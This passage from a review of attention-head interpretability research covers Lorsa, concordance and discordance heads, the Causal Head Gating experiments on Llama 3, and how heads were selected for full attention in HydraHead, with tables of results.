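A head is part of the model, whereas Lorsa is a second model trained to behave like the first. Researchers who ablate a head know exactly which computation they have removed, but the result of ablating a Lorsa head may depend on the 11 per cent of the layer's output that Lorsa fails to explain. Even if Lorsa reproduced the output perfectly, it could compute it differently from the original model. Luger and colleagues raise the same concern about any decomposition whose units do not resemble the model's own heads.

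Heads can also have clear roles once researchers describe them in terms of features. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to "banana" in the first case, and a different group, "discordance heads", did so in the second. The two groups respond to the same pairs of features with opposite signs. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing the output of a single head could be enough to change the answer. The heads also distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23, so their role is broader than checking colours, although the researchers do not yet know how broad.

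Heads are also quick to test. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, then adjusted the gates to improve the model's predictions on one task without changing its weights. This takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. They fitted the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close, because a single fit could leave a gate open even on a head that has no effect.

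| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the task | Open | Open |
| Interferes with the task | Closed | Closed |
| Makes no difference | Open | Closed |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating it ten times for each task. The heads' roles often changed between runs. On questions about syntax, fewer than 2 per cent of heads helped in all ten runs, but around 70 per cent helped in at least one. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18 to 38 per cent of heads helping in every run. They conclude that the models contain many alternative sets of heads that can each do the task. If so, a head's role depends partly on which other heads are active, which is evidence against giving it a fixed label.

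The method is still useful for studying groups of heads. Nam and colleagues looked for heads that a model needs to work out a task from examples but not to follow a written instruction. They used six tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and held out each in turn while fitting the gates on the other five. The model could no longer do the held-out task from examples at all, but with instructions its accuracy held up well on three of the six. Different heads therefore seem to support the two abilities, at least for some tasks, though the gates do not show what any of the heads compute.

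That may not matter to engineers. Tan and colleagues used activation patching to choose which heads would keep full attention in HydraHead. They found that 29 of the 448 heads in a small Qwen model were critical for retrieving information from long texts and 407 were safe to replace. Ten layers contained at least one critical head and several replaceable ones, so selecting whole layers would have either kept replaceable heads or removed critical ones. Disabling only the few highest-ranked heads made retrieval collapse, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect.

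They then compared ways of choosing which quarter of the heads would keep full attention. The table shows how often the finished models retrieved a single item from a text.

| Heads that kept full attention | Texts of 16,000–32,000 tokens | Texts of 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Most important in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
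| Most important across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

*Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) also adapts attention to each head. Its method uses a head's query and key weights to determine how many dimensions that head needs when selecting text to read. The method captures 88.1 per cent of the weight that full attention assigns, and computes attention up to 14 times as fast.

Even here, scoring heads one at a time doesn't account for how they are spread across layers. Tan and colleagues kept full attention in only an eighth of the heads. When they chose those heads purely by importance, some layers had none, and accuracy on the longest texts fell to 58.1 per cent. Reserving at least one full-attention head for every layer raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent, even though it meant giving up some higher-ranked heads.
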